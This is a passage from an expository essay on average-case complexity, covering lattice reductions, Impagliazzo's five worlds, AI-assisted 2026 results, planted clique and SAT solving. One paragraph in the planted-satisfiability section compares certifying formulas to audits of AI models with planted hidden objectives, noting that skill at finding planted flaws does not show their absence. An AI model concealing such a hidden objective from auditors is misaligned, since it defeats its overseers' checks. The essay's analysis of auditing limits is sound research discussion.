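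Miklós Ajtai's 1996 reduction has more bearing on cryptography. A lattice is the set of points reachable from the origin by whole-number steps along given directions, and finding a short lattice vector appears to be hard in hundreds of dimensions. Ajtai related the worst case of this problem to random instances of another, which is to find small whole-number coefficients, not all zero, that make given random lists of numbers sum to zero modulo q. His reduction takes any lattice, forms a large box whose edges are known lattice vectors, and cuts the box into small cells. It then draws random lattice points inside the box and labels each point by its cell. The labels are nearly uniform, so a solver for random instances can find small coefficients that make them sum to zero. Applying the same coefficients to the points' positions within their cells gives a lattice vector, which is short because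 the cells are small.

If finding approximately shortest vectors is hard for some lattices, then random instances of Ajtai's problem are hard and one-way functions exist. But the approximation is loose enough that theorists don't expect the lattice problem to be NP-hard, so P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that it is hard.

*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) summarizes a known obstacle: black-box reductions from the worst case to the average case probably do not exist for NP-complete problems, which are the NP-hard problems inside NP. A black-box reduction uses the average-case solver only by sending it queries and reading the answers. The strongest result is from Bogdanov and Trevisan, who proved in 2006 that a non-adaptive reduction, which fixes all its queries before seeing any answers, would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The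 hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate "there is" and "for every", such as whether there is a circuit with 100 gates that gives the right output for every input. Most theorists believe that each further alternation adds harder problems, and a collapse would mean that beyond some point further alternations add none.

The idea behind the proof is that such a reduction would let a checker certify that a formula is unsatisfiable. The reduction turns the formula into random-looking questions, and a powerful prover backs each "yes" answer with a short proof. The prover can cheat only by answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes". A checker who knows roughly what share of the answers should be "yes" will notice if the prover gives far fewer.

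Shuichi Hirahara overcame this obstacle in 2018 for one kind of problem. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. Hirahara proved that if NP is easy on average in the errorless sense, where an algorithm may answer "don't know" but is never wrong, then an efficient algorithm can approximate this length for every string. To test a string x, the algorithm mixes it with a random seed to produce a string k bits longer than the seed. If x has a description much shorter than k bits, that description and the seed together describe the mixture in fewer bits than its length, so an errorless solver never labels the mixture incompressible. If x has no short description, the solver cannot distinguish the mixture from a random string, so it usually labels the mixture incompressible, as it does most random strings.

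The last step is the only one that doesn't treat the solver as a black box, because it depends on the solver being a short, fast program. If the solver could tell the mixtures from random strings, its code plus about k extra bits would make a fast program for printing x, so x would have a short description after all. Hirahara's theorem doesn't exclude Heuristica, but a proof that his approximation problem is NP-hard would exclude it.

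In 2021 Hirahara proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that takes 2^O(n/log n) steps. Ignoring constants, an instance of 1,000 bits would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. He also proved that some NP problem is hard on average if any NP problem whose instances never have more than one solution needs more than 2^O(n/log n) steps in the worst case.

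*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works out what it would take to replace Hirahara's bound with a polynomial. It compares two versions of the problem of approximating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. In the standard version, an algorithm must tell strings with a short program that runs in t steps from strings with no comparably short program even when the time limit rises to a power of t. In the mild version, the limit rises only by a fixed polynomial in the length of the string, so the two kinds of string are harder to tell apart. When the short programs may call on solvers for problems in the hierarchy, the standard version is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the mild version is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. So ruling out a Heuristica for the hierarchy is equivalent to showing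 that a fast algorithm for the standard version gives one for the mild version. The paper also proves that no argument can show this if it would still hold when every program gets the same arbitrary extra subroutine, which rules out many standard arguments in complexity theory.

Their proof also indicates which instances would be hard if the hierarchy were easy on average. Its algorithm solves an instance in about 2ᵈ steps, where d is the difference in length between the shortest fast program that outputs the instance and the shortest such program of any speed. For typical instances d is at most a multiple of log n, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time. An instance with d = 60 might take 2⁶⁰ steps to solve, but the shortest program that outputs it would take a long time to run, which shows more concretely why hard instances are difficult to produce in Heuristica.

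The boundary between Pessiland and Minicrypt also depends on Kolmogorov complexity. In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that every efficient algorithm gives a wrong answer on at least some fixed inverse-polynomial fraction, such as 1/n³, of random n-bit strings. Most cryptography therefore exists if and only if this one problem is hard on uniformly random inputs. Hirahara's 2018 theorem shows that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness for a similar problem, but only against algorithms that never err, while Liu and Pass require hardness against algorithms that may err without warning. Extending Hirahara's theorem to those algorithms would show that one-way functions exist if the approximation problem is hard in the worst case.

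### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proofs of 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that for some constant c greater than 1, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least cⁿ steps on some formulas with n variables. Its strong form added that, as clauses get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. Researchers had used the two hypotheses to derive precise lower bounds for hundreds of other problems. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the company formalized the result in the proof checker Lean. The algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n, and it also counts the satisfying assignments.

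The refutation removes the premise of every lower bound that assumed either hypothesis, but it doesn't make any known instance easier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The main version tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A refined version still tries every assignment on formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer will ever store a formula large enough to benefit.

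The refutation of ETH is consistent with all five worlds, since a running time of 2^o(n) can still exceed every polynomial. It is weak evidence for Algorithmica, because much of the support for ETH was the same kind as the support for P ≠ NP, namely decades of failure to find a better algorithm.

Hirahara's 2021 theorem also assumes that some problem takes a long time to solve. The new algorithm does not weaken the support for that assumption, though this is an inference from the two results. In Hirahara's bound, n is the length of the input in bits, while in ETH it is the number of variables. A formula with v variables needs about log v bits to name each one, so it is at least about v × log v bits long. Trying all 2ᵛ assignments therefore takes only 2^O(n/log n) steps, where n is the formula's length in bits. For example, a formula with 1,000 variables has at least about 10,000 bits, and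 10,000/log 10,000 is about 750, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is within the bound if the constant is 4/3. 3SAT was therefore never hard enough to satisfy Hirahara's assumption, even before the new algorithm.

The assumption has to be about problems with a larger search space relative to their length. One example is deciding whether any n-bit input to a fixed scrambling function produces a given n-bit output, where there are 2ⁿ candidate inputs. Translating this problem into 3SAT adds variables for the steps of the function's computation. If there are n² of them, the new algorithm is only guaranteed to run in 2^o(n²) time, which may be worse than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Even if the translation needs only a constant multiple of n variables, 2^o(n) may be larger than 2^O(n/log n).

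In November, the same two companies proved that VP differs from VNP, a question that had been open since the late 1970s. These classes are the counterparts of P and NP for algebraic circuits, which compute by adding and multiplying numbers. Aaronson reports that in Anthropic's version, a circuit for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations. This bound grows faster than every polynomial but is far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known circuits. OpenAI's bound is slightly lower, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

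VP ≠ VNP doesn't exclude any of the five worlds either. It is a lower bound for algebraic circuits, which can't compare numbers or inspect their digits as ordinary programs can, and the permanent isn't known to be in NP. If someone extended the bound to all randomized programs, the random self-reduction would make the permanent hard on random tables, but the average-case difficulty of NP would still be open.

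A day later OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power of n that describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, and Basu and Sabin quote him as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would rule out Algorithmica but not Heuristica, where the avoidance claim for NP tasks is still true.

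### Broken schemes and refuted worlds

A cryptographic scheme fails if someone inverts the particular function it uses. Minicrypt and Cryptomania require some one-way function to exist, but not any particular one, so breaking one scheme does not refute them. Levin found a single function whose inversion would refute both. Its input contains a short program and some data, and its output contains the program and the result of running it on the data for a limited time. If any one-way function exists, a random input includes a program for it with some fixed probability, however small. Anyone who could invert Levin's function on nearly all inputs could therefore invert every candidate one-way function. To refute Cryptomania alone, someone would have to break every possible method of agreeing on a secret in public.

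In 1995 Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest of his five worlds to the real one, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Every system he knew of depended on factoring or the similar discrete logarithm problem, and Peter Shor had just shown that a quantum computer could solve both. Lattice problems have since become the main replacement. NIST, the US standards institute, based its key-agreement standard, ML-KEM, on lattices with extra algebraic structure that makes it faster. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage support ML-KEM.

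In late November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that uses this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier and evaluated them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). These lattices consist of k components of size n, and for fixed k the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, far fewer than cryptographers had believed necessary. But ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by raising k. At n = 256, n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴, but this figure omits a large constant multiplier in the exponent. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organizations that already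 use the standards to change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement carries more risk than the attack.

Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and none in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. However, CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, which use OpenAI's refutation of ETH and take slightly less than exponential time. These findings weaken one family of candidates for Cryptomania, mainly in a version where attackers have quantum computers, but Cryptomania itself remains possible. Earlier, in August 2026, Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would have been more serious if it had worked. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum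 Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted the claim the same month by proving that the algorithm itself, and not just Simon's analysis of it, cannot work.

The evidence for one-way functions depends less on algebra. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, contrasts public-key schemes, whose mathematical structure gives an attacker something to exploit, with the cipher AES and the hash function SHA-256, which mix their inputs with little structure. He notes that few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to defeat AES or SHA-256. This is a reason to be more confident that the real world is at least Minicrypt than that it is Cryptomania, although the evidence for Minicrypt also rests on failed attacks. Cook also doubts that AI companies are hiding a way to break public-key cryptography, arguing that proving a widely believed theorem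 takes less creativity than finding an attack. The refutation of ETH counts against that argument, because AI models found an algorithm that most theorists had not expected to exist.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity offices said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some current cryptography. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA didn't name the companies or the algorithms, or indicate whether the findings went beyond published ones (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A week earlier, Aaronson had written that he was "virtually certain" AI companies had unpublished cryptographic findings (Basu and Sabin). The NSA's guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged and permits 3,072-bit RSA,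 which relies on the difficulty of factoring, as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet. The agency probably wouldn't permit this if it knew of a practical way to factor such numbers on ordinary computers, but the guidance is little evidence about slower attacks or other schemes.

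## Planted problems, or finding hidden structure in random data

Levin's theory and Impagliazzo's worlds describe NP as a whole, and few natural problems are known to be complete in Levin's sense. Researchers who want to know whether a particular problem is hard on typical instances therefore tend to study planted problems. They hide a solution in random data and ask how prominent it must be before an efficient algorithm can find it. Because they choose the distribution, they can separate two questions that are hard to tell apart in natural data: whether the data contain enough information to reveal the solution, and whether anyone can extract it in a reasonable time.

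### A clique among 10,000 vertices

Jerrum and Kučera introduced the planted clique problem in the 1990s. It starts with a graph, or network, of n vertices, where a coin flip decides whether to link each pair. Someone then picks k vertices at random and links every pair of them, so that they form a clique.

Random graphs contain cliques even when none is planted. A group of 21 vertices has 210 pairs, so it forms a clique with probability 2⁻²¹⁰. A graph with 10,000 vertices has about 2^213.5 such groups, so it contains about 12 cliques of that size on average. For groups of 22 the average is 0.0025, so the largest clique that arises by chance almost always has 21 vertices. The usual formula, 2 log₂ n, gives 26.6 here because it omits terms that become negligible only when n is enormous.

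A planted clique of 30 vertices therefore can't be mistaken for one that arose by chance. *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (2026) gives the best possible test when computing time is unlimited, which is to answer "planted" whenever the graph is likelier under the planted distribution than under the random one. For cliques, the likelihood ratio is the number of k-cliques in the graph divided by the number expected by chance. For k = 30 the expected number is about 2⁻¹⁴⁴, so the test answers "planted" if the graph contains even one.

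Finding the clique is harder. Suppose someone already knows 14 members. An outsider is linked to all 14 with probability 1 in 16,384, so on average fewer than one of the 10,000 outsiders will be, and the vertices linked to all 14 are almost exactly the rest of the clique. Someone who knows no members can try every group of 14, but there are about 10⁴⁵ such groups. With n vertices, the groups need about log₂ n members, so the search takes roughly n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

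A better search builds groups one vertex at a time and drops any group with a missing link. It visits about 2 × 10²⁰ groups, which a large computing centre could manage. The same search visits about 10⁴⁷ groups on a million vertices.

### What efficient methods find

The simplest efficient method is to count each vertex's links. An ordinary vertex among 10,000 has about 5,000, give or take 50. Being in a clique of 800 adds about 400, so the 800 vertices with the most links are almost exactly the clique. Being in a clique of 100 adds only about 50, and about 1,600 ordinary vertices have at least that many extra links by chance.

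Spectral methods pool these weak signals. They give every vertex a positive or negative weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The score is the sum of the products of the two weights in each linked pair, minus the same sum for unlinked pairs, counting each pair twice. In a purely random graph of 10,000 vertices, the highest possible score is about 2√n, or 200. A planted clique of 150 vertices raises it to about 217, while a clique smaller than √n = 100 leaves it at about 200. In 1998, Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov used such weights, which form an eigenvector of the graph's matrix, to identify the clique's members.

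Later methods improved the constant in front of √n. Kunisky and Mao (2026) review them in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* and add one that counts small tree-like patterns of links. The guarantees in the table hold as n grows, so the figures for 10,000 vertices are only indicative. The figure of 800 is an estimate from the calculation above.

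| Method | Clique size it needs | At n = 10,000 | Steps, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting links (Kučera) | a multiple of √(n log n) | 800 | n² |
| Eigenvector (Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov) | 10√n | 1,000 | n³ |
| Message passing, in which vertices repeatedly update estimates from one another (Deshpande and Montanari) | 0.61√n | 61 | n² log n |
| Pattern counting (Kunisky and Mao) | 0.332√n | 33 | n^2.25 |

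The last running time is the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. When Kunisky and Mao wrote in September 2026, the best known exponent was 2.3712, and they pointed out that an exponent of 2 would make their method nearly as fast as reading the graph. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which makes the method faster but rules out an exponent of 2.

All these methods can find smaller cliques if they first guess two of the clique's vertices. If both guesses are right, the two vertices' common neighbours include the rest of the clique but only about a quarter of the other vertices. Searching only among those neighbours doubles the clique's size relative to the square root of the graph's size. About n random guesses are enough to find such a pair, so each halving of the target size multiplies the running time by about n. The running time is still polynomial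 for any fixed fraction of √n, but it soon becomes impractical as the fraction shrinks. By Kunisky and Mao's bounds, finding a clique of 100 among a million vertices takes about n^4.2 steps, or 10²⁵. For clique sizes such as n^0.4, the exponent grows with n, and no known method avoids this.

A statistical-computational gap is the range where the data determine the answer but no known efficient algorithm finds it. The gap is narrow in a graph with 10,000 vertices. With a million vertices, the largest chance clique has 33 vertices while √n is 1,000, and the difference keeps growing with n. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm, known or unknown, finds a planted clique of size k = n^(1/2 − α) even half the time, for any fixed α between 0 and 1/2.

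### Detection, recovery and certification

In *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016), Boaz Barak and colleagues distinguish three tasks, which they call decision, search and refutation. Other authors use the names below.

| Task | What the algorithm does | Where it has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decides whether a graph is purely random or has a planted clique | On most graphs of each kind |
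| Recovery | Names the members of the planted clique | On most graphs with a planted clique |
| Certification | Proves that a graph has no clique of size k | On every graph, though it may fail to find a proof for a few random ones |

Detecting a planted structure can be easy even when recovering it is hard. In a random graph with a million vertices, the number of links averages about 250 billion, with a standard deviation of about 354,000. Planting a single clique of 100 adds only about 2,475 links, so a test that counts links is right just 50.1 percent of the time. Planting a thousand separate cliques of 100 raises the total by seven standard deviations, and the test is then almost always right, though it doesn't identify any clique's members. *Is Planted Coloring Easier than Planted Clique?* (2023) proves that, with several cliques, recovery is hard at sizes where detection is easy, if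 the planted clique conjecture holds.

Certifying that a graph has no clique above a given size is a different task from finding a planted one. The spectral score provides one kind of certificate. Equal weights on the members of any k-clique give a score of k − 1, so if the best score in a graph is 200, the graph has no clique larger than 201, however it was made. Message passing, a fast method, finds planted cliques of about 61 in graphs of the same size. Between 61 and 201, it can therefore find a planted clique, but this certificate can't rule one out.

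For planted clique the difference is only a constant factor, because guessing improves certificates too. Bresler and Jiang found a larger difference for groups whose members are more likely than others to be linked, but not certain to be. In *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023), they show that if a variant of the planted clique conjecture holds, certifying that no such group exists is hard at signal strengths where detecting a planted one is easy.

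The same structure can be hidden in many ways. Planting it by adding links to a random graph gives its members more links than usual, which makes them easier to find. A more careful planter could remove other links to keep the counts normal. Suppose a "quiet" method like this produces graphs that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. A valid certifier never certifies that these graphs lack the structure, since they contain it. An efficient certifier that succeeded on most random graphs would therefore tell the two kinds apart, which contradicts the assumption. So certification is at least as hard as detecting the quietest planting, while a recovery algorithm only has to handle the planting it was designed for. *Improved Certificates for Independence Number in Semirandom Hypergraphs* (2026) cites a partial converse, that if low-degree polynomials (a class of simple tests described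 below) can detect every planting, then a certifier can be built from them.

*Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) connects certification to Levin's errorless standard. It shows that efficient certificates for random graphs exist at some size n^(1/2 − α) if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a random graph has a clique of such a size, in polynomial time on average and without ever being wrong.

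### Noisy parity and planted satisfiability

Learning parity with noise hides a string of secret bits in a list of equations. Each equation names a random subset of the bits and gives its parity, which is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Without errors, about 140 equations are enough to find a 128-bit secret by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to cancel unknowns, in roughly two million steps. If 10 percent of the equations are wrong, 300 still determine the secret, but elimination fails because each addition compounds the errors. A sum of t equations is right with probability (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2, which exceeds one half by 3 in ten million when t = 64. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) makes the standard assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm recovers the secret. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026)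 notes that the problem closely resembles learning with errors, the lattice problem behind ML-KEM. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for a version of learning with errors that has extra algebraic structure, which random parity equations lack. *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude discovered the algorithm.

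Planted satisfiability shows most clearly how finding and certifying differ in difficulty. For example, we can choose a secret true-or-false assignment for a million variables and draw random three-variable clauses until 200 million satisfy it, discarding the rest. Of the eight ways to negate or not negate the variables in a clause, the assignment satisfies seven, and in four of those seven a given variable appears with the sign that matches its secret value. Each variable occurs in about 600 clauses, so it has the matching sign in about 343 and the opposite sign in about 257. Guessing each variable's value from its more common sign gets about 200 of the million wrong. Each wrong guess leaves about 86 clauses unsatisfied, so it is easy to spot and reverse. This method works with 200 clauses per variable, however many variables there are.

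Known efficient methods need about n^1.5 clauses to certify that a purely random formula is unsatisfiable. That is a billion clauses for a million variables, and a formula with a fixed number of clauses per variable falls further short as n grows. Quiet planting suggests why so many are needed. It draws each clause so that the secret assignment makes an odd number of its three parts true, then replaces 2 percent of the clauses with random ones. Both signs of every variable are then equally common, as are all sign combinations for every pair of variables, so a majority vote over the signs doesn't reveal the assignment. The secret assignment still satisfies 99.75 percent of the clauses, whereas no assignment satisfies much more than 90 percent in a purely random formula of this density. An efficient method for certifying that no assignment satisfies 99 percent of a random formula's clauses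 could therefore detect noisy parities on three variables. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) describes that problem as broken only at about n^1.5 equations.

Showing that a system has no hidden flaw requires a certificate. An auditor whose tool finds every flaw that colleagues insert in some known way, as in audits of models with planted objectives, has shown that the tool can find flaws planted that way. If the tool finds 99.9 percent of such flaws and then finds none in a new system, the odds of a flaw of that kind fall about a thousandfold, but the odds of a flaw hidden differently may hardly change. Neural networks aren't random formulas, so the random-formula example doesn't prove that certifying networks is hard, but it does show that skill at finding planted flaws is no evidence of an ability to certify their absence.

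### Evidence from restricted algorithms

A proof of the planted clique conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, so the evidence for the conjecture consists of theorems showing that particular families of algorithms can't solve the problem efficiently.

Barak and colleagues studied sum-of-squares certificates, which generalize the spectral one. At level d, these include every proof that uses polynomials of degree up to d, and finding them takes n^O(d) steps. For a random graph, Barak and colleagues constructed fake statistics about a clique that isn't there. These statistics pass every check at level d, so no certificate at that level can rule out the clique. The result covers clique sizes up to n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)) for a constant c. As Kunisky and Mao note, it does not settle sizes just below √n.

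Statistical-query algorithms work from averages of chosen quantities over the distribution, each given with a small error, rather than from individual samples. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014) reports a theorem that rules out a family of such algorithms for planted cliques smaller than √n. Parities are even harder for these algorithms, because nearly every average is the same whichever parity is hidden. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) derives a lower bound of about 2ⁿ queries for detecting a parity constraint on n hidden bits among 2n. But Gaussian elimination can find the constraint from slightly more than 2n individual samples.

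The overlap gap property concerns the shape of the search space. In *The landscape of the planted clique problem* (2019), Gamarnik and Zadik gave evidence that, for planted cliques well below √n in size, groups of vertices with unusually many links among them contain either very few of the clique's vertices or nearly all of them. An algorithm that improves its guess by small changes would have to cross the gap between these two cases. Such negative results can depend on details of the algorithm, though. Kunisky and Mao mention that the most natural random local search fails even on cliques of order √n, while a variant succeeds.

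The low-degree method is the most widely used of these tools, because researchers can often do the calculation by hand. It considers tests that compute a polynomial f in the links, each counting as 1 or 0. The number of links has degree 1, and the number of triangles has degree 3. The advantage of f is

(average of f on planted graphs − average of f on random graphs) ÷ (standard deviation of f on random graphs).

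For the clique of 100 among a million vertices, the link count has an advantage of 0.007. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if no polynomial of degree somewhat above log n has a large advantage, then no polynomial-time algorithm reliably detects the planting. In a more general form of the conjecture, if polynomials of degree D fail, detection takes about n^D steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Researchers have relied on the method for problems in statistics, network analysis and cryptography.

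### Where the low-degree method fails

Hopkins attached conditions to his conjecture because noiseless parity refutes the version without them. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, recall that polynomials up to a degree proportional to n have zero advantage in detecting random linear equations with a hidden solution, but Gaussian elimination recognizes them. Elimination fails once a few equations are wrong, so Hopkins required the algorithm to work even when a fixed share of the links is replaced with fresh coin flips. He also required that relabelling the vertices leave the planted distribution unchanged, to stop an algorithm from exploiting a few special positions.

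Buhai and colleagues refuted the general form of the conjecture with both conditions in place. They hide the values of a random polynomial in a graph and shuffle the vertices. Small sets of links look exactly random, so the advantage is zero up to a degree close to n, and under the conjecture detection should take nearly exponential time. But an algorithm can do it in n^O(log n) steps by guessing where about log n of the rows went and then applying a decoder for error-correcting codes, which works despite the noise.

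That left the conjecture's polynomial-time form, which *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved in July. In Mao's construction, each vertex has a hidden vector of bits, and a secret random formula applied to two vertices' vectors determines whether they are linked. Mao chooses the vectors so that no small set of them satisfies a linear relation, which makes every small set of links exactly random.

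Mao's test picks a few dozen "anchor" vertices and about √n others, and records each of the others' links to the anchors as a string of bits. It extends each string with the products of its bits, taken up to a certain number at a time, and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the extended strings are linearly dependent. They almost never are in a random graph, but they are in a planted one because the products keep the algebraic structure of the hidden formula. The test still works with noise as long as enough strings contain no replaced links. With 30 anchors and 1 percent of links replaced, 74 percent of the strings stay intact. The test takes about n² steps, no more than it takes to read the graph.

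AI models contributed to the proof. Mao reports that GPT 5.4 had answered that an earlier version of the approach could not work, that discussions with GPT 5.6 led to the final construction, and that GPT 6 helped reduce the running time to n². Mao checked and simplified every proof.

Several related conjectures about noisy parity held that noisy equations are hard to solve whenever they spread widely over the variables, meaning that any small set of equations involves many different variables. In April, Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave a counterexample in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*. They constructed equations that spread almost as widely as possible but can still be solved in polynomial time with noise as high as one third, though the example needs more than polynomially many equations.

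These counterexamples all contain deliberately added algebraic structure. Nobody has noticed any such structure in a planted clique, and none of the counterexamples provides a way to find smaller cliques than known methods can. But they show that a structure can pass every simple statistical test and still be quick to detect for someone who knows what kind of structure to look for. This weakens the general inference that if simple tests detect nothing, nobody can, which matters more when the hidden structure is unfamiliar.

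### How much rests on one conjecture

Hirahara and Shimizu proved that most of the many versions of the planted clique conjecture are equivalent. If an efficient algorithm finds cliques of some size n^(1/2 − α) even once in n^c attempts, for a fixed c, then another finds cliques of a size of the same form, possibly with a different α, with an exponentially small failure rate. The recovery and detection versions are also equivalent. When k is below √n, counting links detects a clique with an advantage of about k²/n, where advantage here means the difference between the probabilities of answering "planted" on the two kinds of graph. Hirahara and Shimizu showed that, if the conjecture holds and the clique's size varies randomly around k, no efficient algorithm does substantially better.

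The equivalence guards against variants that are too strong. An earlier paper had assumed that no efficient algorithm gains an advantage above 1/n, and built further results on that. The assumption was false because counting links gives a larger advantage, which was folklore but not widely known. Hirahara and Shimizu calculated how far to weaken the assumption.

*The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm, 2020) makes the bolder conjecture that n^(log n) search is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. The conjecture is modelled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis but not derived from it, so the October 2026 refutation of that hypothesis doesn't refute the conjecture. However, the evidence for the conjecture is of the same kind as the evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

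Ghosal and colleagues construct public-key encryption from a moderate form of the planted clique conjecture together with a conjecture about noisy linear equations. If both conjectures are true, we live in Cryptomania. The second conjecture covers any sufficiently spread-out system of equations, and Błasiok and colleagues refuted a claim of this kind for parities. Ghosal and colleagues instead use random coefficients modulo a large prime, where they know of no counterexample.

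One of Hirahara and Shimizu's equivalent statements bears on the claim that real instances avoid the hard ones. It replaces random graphs with a worst case over incompressible ones. For some size k just below √n, every efficient algorithm fails on some graph that contains a k-clique and, apart from the saving the clique allows, has almost no shorter description than a list of its links. This kind of hardness requires data with almost no regularity besides the hidden structure. Trained networks, software and human behaviour have a great deal of other regularity, so the conjecture leaves open how hard they are.

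## Why many real instances are easy

Circuits and software have a regularity that random graphs lack, and engineers have translated questions about them into SAT for decades. This makes SAT the best-studied test of the avoidance claim's third premise, that natural distributions put little weight on hard instances. Solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) describe the lack of a rigorous explanation for this as a long-standing gap between theory and practice, and cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis as the theoretical side. The refutation of that hypothesis hasn't closed the gap, because 3SAT still has no known polynomial-time algorithm, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

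### How a modern solver works

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable, then looks for clauses in which every part but one is now false. The remaining part must be true, so the solver sets it, which may force more values. If every part of a clause becomes false, the solver traces which earlier settings caused this conflict, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and goes back to the earliest point where the new clause forces a value.

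For example, suppose a formula contains the clauses

(not a or b) and (not b or not c or d) and (not c or not d).

The solver guesses that a is true, which forces b to be true. It then guesses values for 20 variables that appear in none of these clauses, and guesses that c is true. The second clause now forces d to be true, which makes the third clause false. The conflict came from b and c, so the solver learns the clause (not b or not c). It undoes the 20 irrelevant guesses and sets c to false. A solver that only reversed its latest guess might reach the same conflict again for each of the roughly one million settings of the 20 variables.

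Combining the second and third clauses cancels d and leaves the learned clause. This way of combining clauses is called resolution, and a CDCL solver's work on an unsatisfiable formula amounts to a resolution proof. The solver therefore takes at least as many steps as the shortest such proof. For a formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing, the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n, although a person can refute the formula by counting. Theorists proved this exponential growth without assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis or P ≠ NP, so it holds whether or not those conjectures are true.

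### Which formulas solvers can solve

In the main track of the annual SAT Competition, each solver has 5,000 seconds per formula. An answer of "unsatisfiable" counts only if a separate program can verify the solver's proof. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner solved 327 of 400 formulas. The 2026 winner solved 276. The two results aren't comparable because the formulas changed, and SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gives only a planned range of 300 to 600 for the number of formulas in 2026.

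*Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, gives results for parallel solvers. The group's solver solved 300 formulas with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds per formula. The larger machine had five times as much total computing time and solved one more formula. Splitting the work among so many cores wastes some of that time, but the small gain suggests that many of the unsolved formulas would need far more computing time.

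Solvers fail on random 3SAT formulas at much smaller sizes. The hardest formulas have about 4.27 clauses per variable, near the point where random formulas switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable. Complete solvers, which can prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, can handle several hundred variables at this ratio, and their running time roughly doubles with every 20 variables added. Going from 500 variables to 1,000 therefore multiplies the running time by about 2²⁵, or 33 million. Methods that only search for solutions can handle much larger formulas. One of them, survey propagation, can solve satisfiable formulas with a million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable. As with planted problems, proving that no solution exists is the hard part.

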